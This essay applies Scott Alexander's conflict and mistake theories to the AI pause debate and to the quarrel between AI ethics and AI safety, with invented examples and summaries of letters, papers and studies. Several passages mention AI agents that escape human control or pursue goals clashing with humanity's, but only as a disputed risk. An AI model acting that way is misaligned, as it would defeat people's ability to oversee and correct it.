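Alexander then divided each theory in two. Easy mistake theorists think problems come from stupid people making simple errors, such as denying the evidence for global warming. Hard mistake theorists think the questions are difficult and the evidence is incomplete, as with the contradictory studies of the minimum wage. Easy conflict theorists blame villains who want evil things. Hard conflict theorists see a clash between worldviews that an outsider can understand, such as wanting to end poverty by spreading modern industry and wanting to preserve traditional cultures.

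All four have counterparts in an argument over whether to pause AI development:

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake theory | Opponents of a pause have not bothered to read the arguments | Nobody has enough evidence about systems that do not exist yet |
| Conflict theory | Opponents would risk everyone's life for money | Opponents care more about the cures that faster progress might bring |

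People who hold the hard version of either theory can think their opponents are decent and intelligent. The easy versions involve contempt for them, and an easy mistake theorist can be as contemptuous as an easy conflict theorist.

Under this scheme, Alexander's blog had followed hard mistake theory except in how it treated conflict theorists. He still leaned towards mistake theory, but thought people would have to argue the question case by case. He also admitted it was becoming less plausible that everyone in government was a good person who only needed the right facts.

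### What each theory tells its holder to do

Someone who thinks their opponents are mistaken should collect evidence, publish it and listen to the replies, while someone who thinks the two sides have opposed interests should recruit allies and find out who pays the other side. In the follow-up, Alexander added that mistake theorists like to see themselves as referees who look for ways to avoid a conflict, such as religious freedom, federalism or an agreement to accept the findings of neutral scientists. Most conflict theorists he had met thought avoiding the fight would suit the enemy better than it suited them.

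Conflict theorists can still debate, and debate well, if it helps them win. Alexander suggested that they differ from mistake theorists in arguing for a side they have already taken, rather than letting the arguments decide which side they take. A good mistake theorist should also prefer honest debate to propaganda, even when the propaganda would persuade just as many people.

The two theories differ most sharply over punishment. LessWrong's reference page on the distinction illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat in every round. A "tit for tat" player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This deters deliberate cheating, but if players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, one slip sets off repeated retaliation, and in the long run two tit-for-tat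 players cooperate only half the time.

A more forgiving player copies cooperation every time but copies cheating only 90% of the time. If each player accidentally makes the wrong move in one round out of a hundred, two forgiving players would cooperate about 92% of the time. But a forgiving player will also sometimes let someone get away with cheating on purpose.

A conflict theorist assumes that the other player broke the rules deliberately and will respond to punishment. A mistake theorist assumes that the violation was an accident and that punishment will start a feud. If two companies agreed to limit the size of their AI systems and one exceeded the limit, the other would have to decide whether the violation was deliberate before it could respond sensibly.

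### Three people and a pause

A small example with invented numbers shows how belief and interest can lead to the same position. Suppose a pause in AI development would remove the risk of a catastrophe, and a person supports the pause if

probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > cost of the pause to that person

| Person | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of pause | Position |
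|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | Supports |
| Ben | 1% | 100 | 1 | 5 | Opposes |
| Carla | 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 | Opposes |

Ben and Carla vote the same way for different reasons. Ben has the same stake as Anna but thinks catastrophe is much less likely. Carla agrees with Anna about the danger but would lose four times as much from a pause.

If Anna finds evidence that raises Ben's estimate to 10%, his expected loss rises to 10 and he changes sides. The same evidence doesn't change Carla's position, because she already believed the chance was 10%. Anna would have to convince her that it was above 20%, reduce what she would lose from the pause, or outvote her. Mistake theory explains Ben's opposition and conflict theory explains Carla's, so neither theory alone explains the opposition as a whole.

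Carla's 20 might be the value of her shares in an AI company, but it might also reflect a less selfish concern, such as a sick child waiting for a drug that AI could help discover. People can also disagree about how bad the loss would be. Anna includes future generations and puts it at 100, while someone who cares only about people now alive may put it at 30. At a 10% risk, that person's expected loss is only 3, so the pause is not worth giving up 5. Better forecasts would not remove this conflict of values.

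A conflict of interest need not always end in a fight, either. One of Alexander's readers, John Schilling, argued in the follow-up that mistake theorists can accept that people are selfish. They hold that a negotiated settlement would be best for everyone in almost every real conflict, so failing to negotiate is the mistake. In the example, a pause would leave Carla worse off by 10, while Anna and the newly persuaded Ben would each gain 5, which together would only just compensate her. If a fourth person with Anna's beliefs and stake joined them, the three could pay Carla 11 and all four would be better off. This works only if payment can make up for Carla's loss, as it cannot for the loss of a child.

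### When interests shape beliefs

In practice, people's estimates of a risk can depend on what they stand to lose by acting on it. Carla may find it uncomfortable to oppose the pause while believing the risk is 10%, and gradually persuade herself that it is 1%. She would then sincerely give the same reason as Ben. An observer could ask them both whether they would support a pause if the risk were 10%. Ben would say yes, but Carla, if she answered honestly, would say no or find another objection.

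Alexander raised this difficulty himself in the 2018 follow-up. He thought that almost no one, apart from lobbyists and publicists, argued for things they did not believe. When a think tank published a biased paper, he assumed that it had recruited people who already agreed with it. As a psychiatrist, he had himself argued for letting psychologists prescribe drugs, which would cost him money. But he wrote that if people support policies that suit them because bias makes those policies look right, curing the bias could change their minds, and conflict theory starts to sound like mistake theory.

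Some of the difference between conflict theories and mistake theories is only wording. "He wants more power" is a conflict theory. "He has an unconscious bias towards whatever gives him more power" sounds like a mistake theory, although the accusation is nearly the same. It is more useful to ask whether he would change his mind if someone showed him the bias.

Conflict theorists like to cite the tobacco companies, which hired scientists to spread misinformation about smoking and cancer. *Some Remarks on the Nature of Political Conflict*, a 2018 LessWrong post, argues that people who treat politics as war and ignore their opponents are the most likely to deceive themselves as those companies did. It bases this on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people reach moral judgments by intuition, find reasons afterwards, and sometimes change their minds when they talk to others. This is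 good advice about one's own mind, but it is less helpful to someone facing the tobacco companies, since a company that pays for misinformation will not stop because somebody refutes it.

Alexander was much less tentative when he returned to the subject in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (February 2025). He argued that self-interest cannot drive most political activity, because of the free-rider problem. A tax cut might save $50,000 for someone who earns $1 million a year, but a selfish person still would not campaign for it. If a million other rich people were already campaigning, one more would make almost no difference, and if nobody were, one person could not win alone.

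His main example was the first Trump administration's 2017 limit on a tax deduction. By his estimate it cost the average member of the coastal elite about 5% of their salary, yet the newspapers such people run hardly mentioned it. They wrote far more about vaccines, where he saw no conflict of interest. Depending on whether vaccines work, either the people who refuse them or the people who accept them are making a terrible mistake and endangering their own children for nothing.

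The tax example is weaker now because Congress raised the limit to $40,000 in July 2025, after several Republicans from high-tax states refused to support the wider tax bill without an increase. The free-rider argument is also weaker when a few people or companies have a lot at stake, and Alexander allowed an exception for anyone as powerful as Elon Musk.

His own explanation was that people support whatever makes them feel good about themselves. He thought the rich fight taxes partly because they hear "tax the rich" as an accusation that they don't deserve their money. He classed this as motivated reasoning, which strong evidence can overcome. He inferred that a movement could win more of what it wants by humiliating fewer people, but he did not expect any movement to try.

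A commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 24, 2025* (2025), a discussion on The Motte, replied that conflict theory was never only about money, because people will damage their own interests for the reward of beating a rival group. Another thought Alexander was wrong to assume that only material interests count. They had a point, because Alexander had narrowed his definition. In 2018 he described hard conflict theorists as seeing a clash of worldviews, but by 2025 he was defining conflict theory as the belief that disagreements come from *material* conflict. His evidence counts against that belief, but it does little to refute the broader claim that people have opposed values, and the groups he describes as competing to humiliate each other are themselves in conflict.

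### Objections to the distinction

Several readers complained in 2018 that Alexander had described conflict theorists from the outside. He had said that a conflict theorist would answer an article about the economics of bad government by calling the economics racist. The critic who had objected to the hospital example replied that socialists discuss self-serving officials all the time, and that the subject is an obvious example of conflicting interests. One reader who thought Alexander might be serving an elite said he would still have to prove Alexander wrong, because otherwise nobody else would believe him. Another warned that the label could be used against opponents, since people may stop listening to someone they suspect of conflict theory.

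Alexander accepted much of this but defended the terms as rough labels, like "left" and "right" or "introvert" and "extravert", which are useful although hardly anyone fits them perfectly. That defence is reasonable when the terms describe a tendency, but not when someone uses them to predict how a particular opponent will argue. A later writer on LessWrong found a related fault among mistake theorists, who often treat conflict theorists as mistake theorists who have the facts wrong, and so never answer the claim that interests are opposed.

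Another objection is that most disputes have both causes. One reader compared Alexander to someone watching two carpenters, one who believes that nails hold buildings together and one who believes that screws do. Another reader explained how a mistake can turn into a conflict. American officials set the prices that Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays for treatments, and they sometimes set one too high by mistake. Doctors then train in the overpaid speciality, companies buy the equipment, and whole towns come to depend on the income. By the time anyone tries to correct the mistake, many people have good reason to resist.

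A third group of disputes comes from a lack of trust rather than from error or opposed interests. Suppose two AI companies both have Anna's numbers, and a pause removes the danger only if both join it. If both pause, each loses 5. If both continue, each faces an expected loss of 10. A company that pauses alone loses the 5 and still faces the 10, for a total of 15. The companies agree on every fact, and both prefer a joint pause to a race. But each should pause only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If neither is that confident, both will race.

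Neither company has reasoned badly from what it knows, though a mistake theorist might call this a mistake. A conflict theorist might look for a villain, but there is none. The companies need some way to check on each other, and if they assume hostility instead, they may create it. One of Alexander's readers described conflict theory as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who treat their opponents as uncompromising enemies tend to make them so.

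In mechanism design, economists write rules under which selfish people produce good results. Alexander counted this kind of work as closer to mistake theory because the economists try to manage conflict rather than win it. Others have counted it as conflict theory because it assumes people are selfish. It fits neither theory well, since it accepts that interests differ but denies that power alone has to settle those differences.

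### Theories of quarrels, not kinds of people

In August 2019 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and friendly critic of Alexander, applied the distinction in *Response To (SlateStarCodex): Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*. Alexander had defended billionaires who give to charity. Mowshowitz agreed with all his central points but thought the post would backfire, because the opponents were "all pure conflict theorists" whom no argument would persuade.

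Alexander answered that Rob Reich, one of the best-known critics of such giving, had thanked him for taking his work seriously and promised a reply. He also pointed to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who seemed to have some sympathy for the critics and had once changed his mind about AI risk after reading the arguments. Mowshowitz called this "good data" and softened his prediction, though he still thought Reich saw the matter as a struggle between democracy and private interests. Alexander's examples show that it was wrong to call all the critics unreachable, but not that most of them would listen, since he had naturally picked the people most likely to.

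A reader who had followed the exchange concluded that the labels "conflict theory" and "mistake theory" should be applied to explanations of particular disagreements, not to people. Suppose Alice has power over Bob and finds convenient reasons to take what is his. Bob gets angry and tries to organise against her. Charlie tells Bob that Alice has misunderstood and will stop once someone explains, so Bob suspects Charlie of working for Alice. Bob is right to explain Alice's behaviour with conflict theory but wrong to explain Charlie's that way, because Charlie is honestly mistaken. Someone who applied either theory to both disagreements would get one of them wrong.

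### Who did the hard work

Within weeks, the AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected Alexander's verdict that conflict theory is less helpful overall. His main argument in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018) was that people can be mistake theorists only because conflict theorists have already done most of the hard work. EA Forum's summary gives the example of progressive taxation. Today, designing a rational tax code may be better than shouting "tax the rich", but there might be no progressive taxes to redesign if earlier campaigners had not shouted. The largest gains often come from overruling the people who benefit from the status quo.

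A mistake theorist can reply that somebody still has to work out when fighting is the best method, and that conflict theory is little help with that. Ngo's argument is also more about what gets results than what causes disagreement. Campaigners can defeat people who are honestly mistaken, and people with opposed interests sometimes strike a bargain.

*Is utilitarianism the result of a Conflict Theory singularity?*, a LessWrong reply to Ngo, suggests that the hard work was settling whose welfare counts. Conflict theorists fight over that question, while mistake theorists take the answer as given and ask how to do the most good. Abolishing slavery looks like correcting an obvious oversight to someone who already counts every human equally, but it was a struggle at the time because many people did not count slaves. The post's modern example is animals, whose welfare some people weigh heavily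 and others ignore.

Whether such disputes are fundamentally conflicts depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong, undecided between the two theories, argued that if everyone's values would eventually converge after enough reflection, all present conflicts are really mistakes, and that otherwise some are permanent. He didn't expect anyone to find out soon which is the case. He added that people this unsure about values should also be unsure how selfish to be, so anyone who endangers everyone else to seize power is probably making a mistake even by his own standards. Even if this argument is sound, it would not help Anna win Carla's vote this year.

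### How people explain their opponents

Psychologists have studied how people choose between these explanations during a dispute. In the 1990s Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described "naive realism", the feeling that one sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. Someone who feels this way usually explains disagreement by deciding that others are uninformed, irrational, or biased by ideology or self-interest. Explanations based on ignorance or irrationality are mistake theories, and those based on self-interest are conflict theories. With any of them, a person can avoid considering that he might be wrong.

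In five studies published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges tested how nearly 3,000 American, Israeli and Palestinian participants judged motives. Democrats and Republicans said their own party fought mainly out of love for its own side and the other party mainly out of hatred. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same bias toward each other. Israelis with a stronger bias tended to be less willing to negotiate and less hopeful of a settlement.

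Both sides gave the same flattering account of themselves, so at least one side in each pair had probably misjudged the other. An easy conflict theory can therefore feel obvious to both sides of a dispute without being true of either. But the bias shrank when Waytz and his colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money for describing the other party's motives accurately.

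## AI ethics and AI safety described as conflict and mistake

People in AI ethics and AI safety both want companies and governments to take more care with AI, yet many of them distrust each other. In November 2022, Scott Aaronson was a quantum computing researcher spending a year at OpenAI on safety research. He said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that month that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival rebel groups in a Monty Python film. He also said he had only recently learned that the two names were not synonyms.

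Aaronson, who warned that he was oversimplifying radically, offered two explanations for the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. The first was that the two communities have such different worries that each might feel the other is completely missing the point. The second was that people in AI ethics are almost all on the political left, while people in AI safety are often centrists or libertarians. A mistake theorist would pursue the first explanation and a conflict theorist the second.

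### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that the letter also drew deeply felt criticism from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the harm that AI does.

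The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, but Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticised the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They called the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imaginary. In their view, people should worry about companies that exploit workers, take other people's data and gather power into a few hands.

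"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) warned that software that believably imitates people brings "risk of extreme harms", a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted a week before the pause letter appeared. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-writers were also worried about the technology, but they disagreed with the letter about which harms to expect and who would be responsible for them.

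In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. According to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the two letters set off a surge of complaints that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more ordinary problems, and a few critics suspected that the signatories intended this.

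The Stochastic Parrots reply is hard to classify as either conflict theory or mistake theory. It accused the letter's signatories of a factual error in believing that powerful digital minds were coming, but its points about exploitation and power described a conflict of interests between AI companies and everyone else. The companies could be exploiting their workers even if such minds were close, but the exploitation would then no longer be a reason to ignore the minds.

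### Who has used the terms

Soon after the May statement, a contributor to the EA Forum wrote that hostility between the two camps was growing on Twitter, mostly from one side, and called it a "textbook case" of mistake versus conflict theory. The writer was pessimistic but hoped for a coalition, however uneasy, and asked readers to explain why the pessimism was unfounded. The writer added that if the other side keeps defecting, "it's probably time to start defecting back".

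In one comment, this contributor asked to be talked out of a view, as a mistake theorist would, and recommended retaliation, as a conflict theorist would. When another reader asked what fighting back would involve, the suggestions ranged from correcting misunderstandings in neighbouring communities to considering legal action over the worst accusations. The contributor admitted to having no strategy and to being upset by a week of online argument. The account describes well how the quarrel felt from one side, but it is not a study of the other side.

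Few writers explicitly apply the frame to these two communities, and those who do make informal remarks of this kind. Alexander himself described the quarrel differently, as a failure to notice a shared interest, in a December 2022 post that Häggström quotes. He wrote that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs, so people who wanted less racist AI and people who did not want AI to kill them should get on the same side immediately.

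The most formal use of the terms is in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), in which six researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss a different disagreement. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI do what people want, and the researchers liken much thinking about it to mistake theory. They write that many who work on alignment assume that rational people would eventually agree about values if they had enough time and information and were free from bias.

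Leibo and colleagues' main example is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal treats present disagreements as noise to filter out. They doubt that these disagreements would ever disappear. Cultures differ over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort, and more education does not seem to remove such differences. Leibo and colleagues would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

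In the version they posted online, Leibo and colleagues placed themselves closer to conflict theory, though not in Alexander's political sense. They want disagreement managed through courts, negotiation and local rules, and they want AI systems to behave suitably in each setting. Like mechanism design, their proposal fits neither of Alexander's theories well.

Readers of the online version objected that few people in AI safety are looking for the one true morality, and that most would be delighted with a machine that did not kill everyone. One reader quoted a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors. A co-author replied that people can recognise the difference between these two goals and still conflate them in their theories. The reader who quoted Yudkowsky also guessed that AI safety people are mostly conflict theorists, because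 the orthogonality thesis allows a very intelligent machine to have goals that clash with ours, and nobody could expect to argue it out of them.

Both descriptions can be right, because a researcher may think that humans would agree if they understood each other better, and also that people would have to use force to stop a machine with the wrong goals. Disagreement among humans is separate from conflict with a machine, and both are separate from the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.

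### Power and error in AI ethics

The best evidence for describing AI ethics as conflict theory is that many of its writers ask who holds power. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri told colleagues to stop asking whether AI is good or fair and to ask how it shifts power. She wanted researchers to listen to the people AI systems monitor and classify, not only to those who build and buy the systems.

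Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took a similar approach to AI safety itself in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that discriminatory attitudes from eugenics had persisted, and that companies use the language of safety to escape accountability.

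So far this is almost pure conflict theory, but the same paper also contains an engineering argument. Engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. Nobody has defined the purpose or the conditions of a system meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres concluded that nobody can properly test it for safety, and they urged researchers to build systems for specific tasks. That argument could be wrong. Developers do test general-purpose models for particular dangerous abilities, although passing such tests does not show that a model is safe in every use. But answering the argument would require discussing testing rather than eugenics.

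Kalluri's article also makes both kinds of claim. She argued that a field that believes itself neutral will fail to notice biased data, which is a claim about error, and will build systems that serve the powerful, which is a claim about interests.

Bender has made technical claims throughout her career as a critic of AI. She told TIME that anyone who expects a machine-learning system to learn things that are not in its training data is "expecting magic". More recently, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist, and examined how people have used the idea to decide where money goes and how they treat one another. Her claim about power depends on the factual one, because if the term did refer to something coherent and close at hand, directing money to it might be reasonable.

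Some of the best-known work in AI ethics also proceeds much as a mistake theorist would recommend. In 2018, researchers published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis software. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini later retested the products and reported in 2019 that all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The companies may not have known about the fault and been glad to correct it, or they may not have cared until publicity put pressure on them. Publishing the figures made sense in either case, so the researchers did not have to decide which explanation was right.

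### A shared problem and a list of opponents

AI safety fits mistake theory best when people in the field describe alignment as an unsolved technical problem. A machine that killed everyone would kill shareholders and warehouse workers alike, so nobody would have an interest in building it, and anyone who did would be making a mistake. On this view, the natural remedy is research, and enough public explanation to give the researchers time.

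People share an interest in surviving AI, but their interests conflict on some other questions about it. A pause would hurt some people much more than others. If alignment succeeded, somebody would have to decide whose instructions the machine followed, and a system that reliably obeyed its owner might be very bad for the owner's employees. Bristow and colleagues make a related complaint about the word "alignment". To them, "misalignment" seems a euphemism when a biased program ruins someone's credit score, and the word obscures the choice of whose preferences the program should serve.

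Many people in AI safety already think about companies as a conflict theorist would. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the EA Forum, traced the harms of AI to companies' power to make decisions that affect everyone without any oversight. The post noted that Google and Microsoft had dismissed people who worked on ethics. It cited Bender and Gebru alongside Yudkowsky and Carlsmith as people who had all described harms that the companies felt entitled to risk. Protesters from PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that wants a halt to the most powerful systems, have demonstrated outside AI companies' offices, and such protesters do not assume that the people inside merely need better information.

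Neither persuasion nor pressure is exclusive to one community, and the two communities even differ about blame in the opposite way from what the labels suggest. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in which AI ethics holds that developers have a great deal of control over what AI does and should answer for it, while AI safety sees them as partly trapped by competition and geopolitics. If developers are free to choose, critics can ask them to choose better and refute their excuses. But a better argument may change developers' minds without changing what they do if competition leaves them little choice.

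### Forecasts and values

Bristow and colleagues suggest that the quarrel stems partly from a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Most people in AI safety think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents that nobody can control, while most people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disagreements about urgency, money, regulation and good faith.

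The naive realism that Ross and Ward described helps explain that last consequence. A disagreement about facts can lead each side to something close to a conflict theory of the other. Someone who considers uncontrollable AI a fantasy may decide that people who warn of it want money or importance, while someone who considers the danger obvious may decide that ideology blinds those who deny it.

One online commenter with a background in the social sciences predicted that people in AI ethics would start to sound like people in AI safety if it became undeniable that killer robots would be marching in the streets within a week. The commenter also predicted that people in AI safety would find social harms much more pressing if strong evidence showed that AI progress had reached a dead end. Both predictions seem plausible, and they support mistake theory. But both scenarios involve near-certainty,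 which would end most disagreements, so they do not show how either group would respond to the ambiguous evidence that people usually have.

The two fields differ in their values as well as their forecasts. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values, since it aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to equality or to those who are worst off.

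An invented example shows how the two kinds of difference interact. Suppose a fund could pay either for research that would lower the chance of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point, or for repairs to a faulty computer system that wrongly cuts off benefits to 10,000 poor families. With eight billion people alive, the research would save eight million lives on average. Even a trustee who gives much more weight to the poor would find it hard to prefer the repairs, since many of those eight million would be poor too. Now suppose the trustee thinks the research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. The average falls to eight lives, and most people would repair the benefits system whatever their theory of justice.

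In this example the forecast matters more than the values. That would change for a trustee who refuses to weigh very unlikely disasters against harms that are certain, or who thinks society owes a special debt to people its institutions already treat unjustly, because no forecast would settle whether either view is right.

### Whether there was ever a schism

In a July 2023 essay, Emily Bender argued that the common description of the quarrel as a "schism" was ahistorical, because AI ethics and AI safety had never been one community.

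Bristow and colleagues give a history that supports her on this point. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, among other subjects. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems about controlling machines, and many of its current members came to it through a movement concerned with existential risk. In many cases the two groups had hardly dealt with each other before they began to quarrel.

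Whether the AI ethics and AI safety communities were ever united affects how someone might try to bring them together. People who believe in a schism will look for the misunderstanding that caused it and expect that clearing it up will reunite the two sides. If the communities were always separate, they have to find a reason to cooperate for the first time. Even if Bender is right, they may still have factual disagreements to discuss, and one side could be wrong.

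Bristow and colleagues also object to dividing the dispute into two camps. They call the division a "false binary" and the usual portraits of both sides stereotypes. People disagree about many questions, including whether AI will soon do most jobs, whether open release of powerful models is dangerous, and whether talk of extinction helps companies. Positions on these questions may correlate somewhat, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. Accelerationists, security specialists, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries do not belong to either camp.

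The three researchers also think a binary could be self-fulfilling. People who believe there are two sides will feel pressure to join one and adopt its opinions on every question. To counter this, they recommend "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.

They withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name because the subject was so sensitive. That is understandable, but it means that outsiders cannot check some of the grievances they list. They also say they believe that only a minority reject the idea of building bridges, but they give no count.

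In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier divided the debate into three groups: people who fear catastrophe, people who want to correct present injustices and people who worry about national security. This is a conflict theory with three sides rather than two, since he describes all of them as wanting power.

Häggström uses a different set of three camps, ethics, safety and accelerationism, and shows that each pair has been allied against the third in somebody's account. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued together against two people from AI safety. Torres pairs safety with accelerationism because both have roots in the TESCREAL movements, and expects the safety camp to join the race to superintelligence as soon as it thinks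 alignment is solved. Häggström prefers to pair ethics with safety, since both want caution. He used to find Torres's grouping absurd but now concedes some evidence for it, such as company heads who signed the extinction statement and kept racing. People choose the pair according to the question they have in mind, which suggests that the field doesn't divide along a single line.

### An objection or a temperament

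Häggström, who says his heart is mostly on the AI safety side, expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet. Instead he found that such demands come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in AI safety almost never complained to him about AI ethicists' work, only about being told to stop talking.

That is a fair warning against treating the hostility as equal. But people can also mistreat a rival field by ignoring it, and counting demands would miss this. Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from AI ethics, including that people in AI safety dismissed its concerns as "pet issues" and disregarded its expertise, and that companies punished employees for raising those concerns. Whether AI safety receives more money and attention is disputed. If it does, its members would have less reason to ask the other side to step back.

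Häggström then asks why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. He thinks they rarely give reasons and that the reasons they do give are weak, so he looks for psychological explanations, in what he calls the most speculative part of his essay. He suggests that some may have mocked science fiction in their talks so often that they came to believe their own jokes, and that others see every social problem as a struggle between privileged and marginalised groups, so they have trouble understanding a danger that would kill everybody equally. He also blames his own side, because longtermists may have given the impression that the danger is not urgent by talking about people who might live thousands of years from now. He now prefers to say that everyone alive could die within years.

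The second of these explanations comes very close to calling AI ethicists conflict theorists, and it shows what is wrong with the label. Suppose an AI ethicist says that warnings of extinction help companies look powerful, attract investment and influence regulation, and a listener decides that she says this because she sees power struggles everywhere. Her habits of mind may well have led her to the claim, but they have no bearing on whether it is true. Checking it would mean looking at what companies gained from the warnings. Bristow and colleagues, who want the two sides to cooperate, accept that companies benefit and say that some in AI ethics would like people in AI safety to admit it.

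The origins of the label "conflict theorist" aren't neutral either, since people from the circles around Slate Star Codex apply it to their own critics. They usually use "mistake theorist" to mean someone who listens to evidence, so a critic who accepts the label "conflict theorist" partly concedes that she doesn't. If she rejects it and says that the people using it have interests of their own, she seems to confirm it.

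The label "TESCREAL" can be used in a similar way against the other side. It links people who warn that AI may escape control to a movement with disreputable ancestors, and their arguments can then be dismissed because of that link. Bristow and colleagues respond by distinguishing the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. Someone may reject a version that treats superintelligence as humanity's destiny and still want to prevent accidents with powerful machines. Bristow and colleagues ask critics to say which parts of the research the bad ideas have affected.

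Häggström himself has the habit he complains about. He accuses Gebru and Torres of a "malicious cut" in quoting Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that replacement by machines was a more serious threat than bias. According to Häggström, they left out the ending, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. That would badly misrepresent Hinton. But "malicious" is a claim about motive, and we cannot tell from a missing half-sentence alone whether Gebru and Torres meant to deceive anyone or thought the comparison was the part that mattered.

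### Measures that both have supported

People in AI ethics and AI safety have sometimes wanted the same things from governments and companies, whatever they think of each other's motives. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on the EA Forum, contrasts the vocabulary of AI safety, such as utility functions and incentives, with that of AI ethics, such as fairness and accountability, and finds that the differences do not seem to matter for policy recommendations. Bristow and colleagues give three open letters as examples of broad collaboration. One asked the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, another called for restrictions on sexual and other deepfakes made without consent, and the third asked companies to promise not to punish outside researchers who test their systems.

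A larger case came in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, spoke against the measure at a congressional hearing. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill. State attorneys general, governors and children's groups had fought it too, so the two communities can claim only part of the credit.

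AI ethics and AI safety advocates did not have to agree about extinction risk to oppose the proposed ban on state AI laws, because it threatened legislation that each group wanted. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, and California was considering protections for employees who warn of catastrophic risks at AI companies. A conflict theorist would predict this kind of alliance between groups with a common opponent, but its members also had to persuade senators who had no stake in either measure.

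Some people have tried to build more lasting cooperation between the two sides. The ethicist Wendell Wallach warned people in the field against a "witch-hunt among would-be allies", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point to the recent launch of an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Open hostility is rarer in research than on social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 32 of some 3,500 papers as confrontational, while more than 95% did not engage with the other side.

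Two sides can agree on a measure and still suspect each other's reasons for supporting it. One EA Forum commenter worried that people in AI safety might back rules on existing AI only to slow the development of more powerful systems, and that people in AI ethics would turn on them after finding out. Allies who gave that reason openly would still be useful while the rule was under debate. The two sides would have to bargain again once someone proposed a rule that slowed AI down without helping the people AI already harms.

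## What studies show about the divide and about persuasion

Most accounts of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety rely on open letters, essays and participants' memories. Some researchers have instead tried to measure how separate the two communities are, by counting how often their members write papers together and comparing what the papers are about. Others have had people who disagree about AI risk argue for weeks or months, and recorded whether their estimates of the risk moved closer together.

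### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller (proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, 2026), covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller selected these from an initial 102,329, taken from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 keywords typical of safety research or 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard those that were off topic.

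A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by pooling the keywords from each author's papers, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection.

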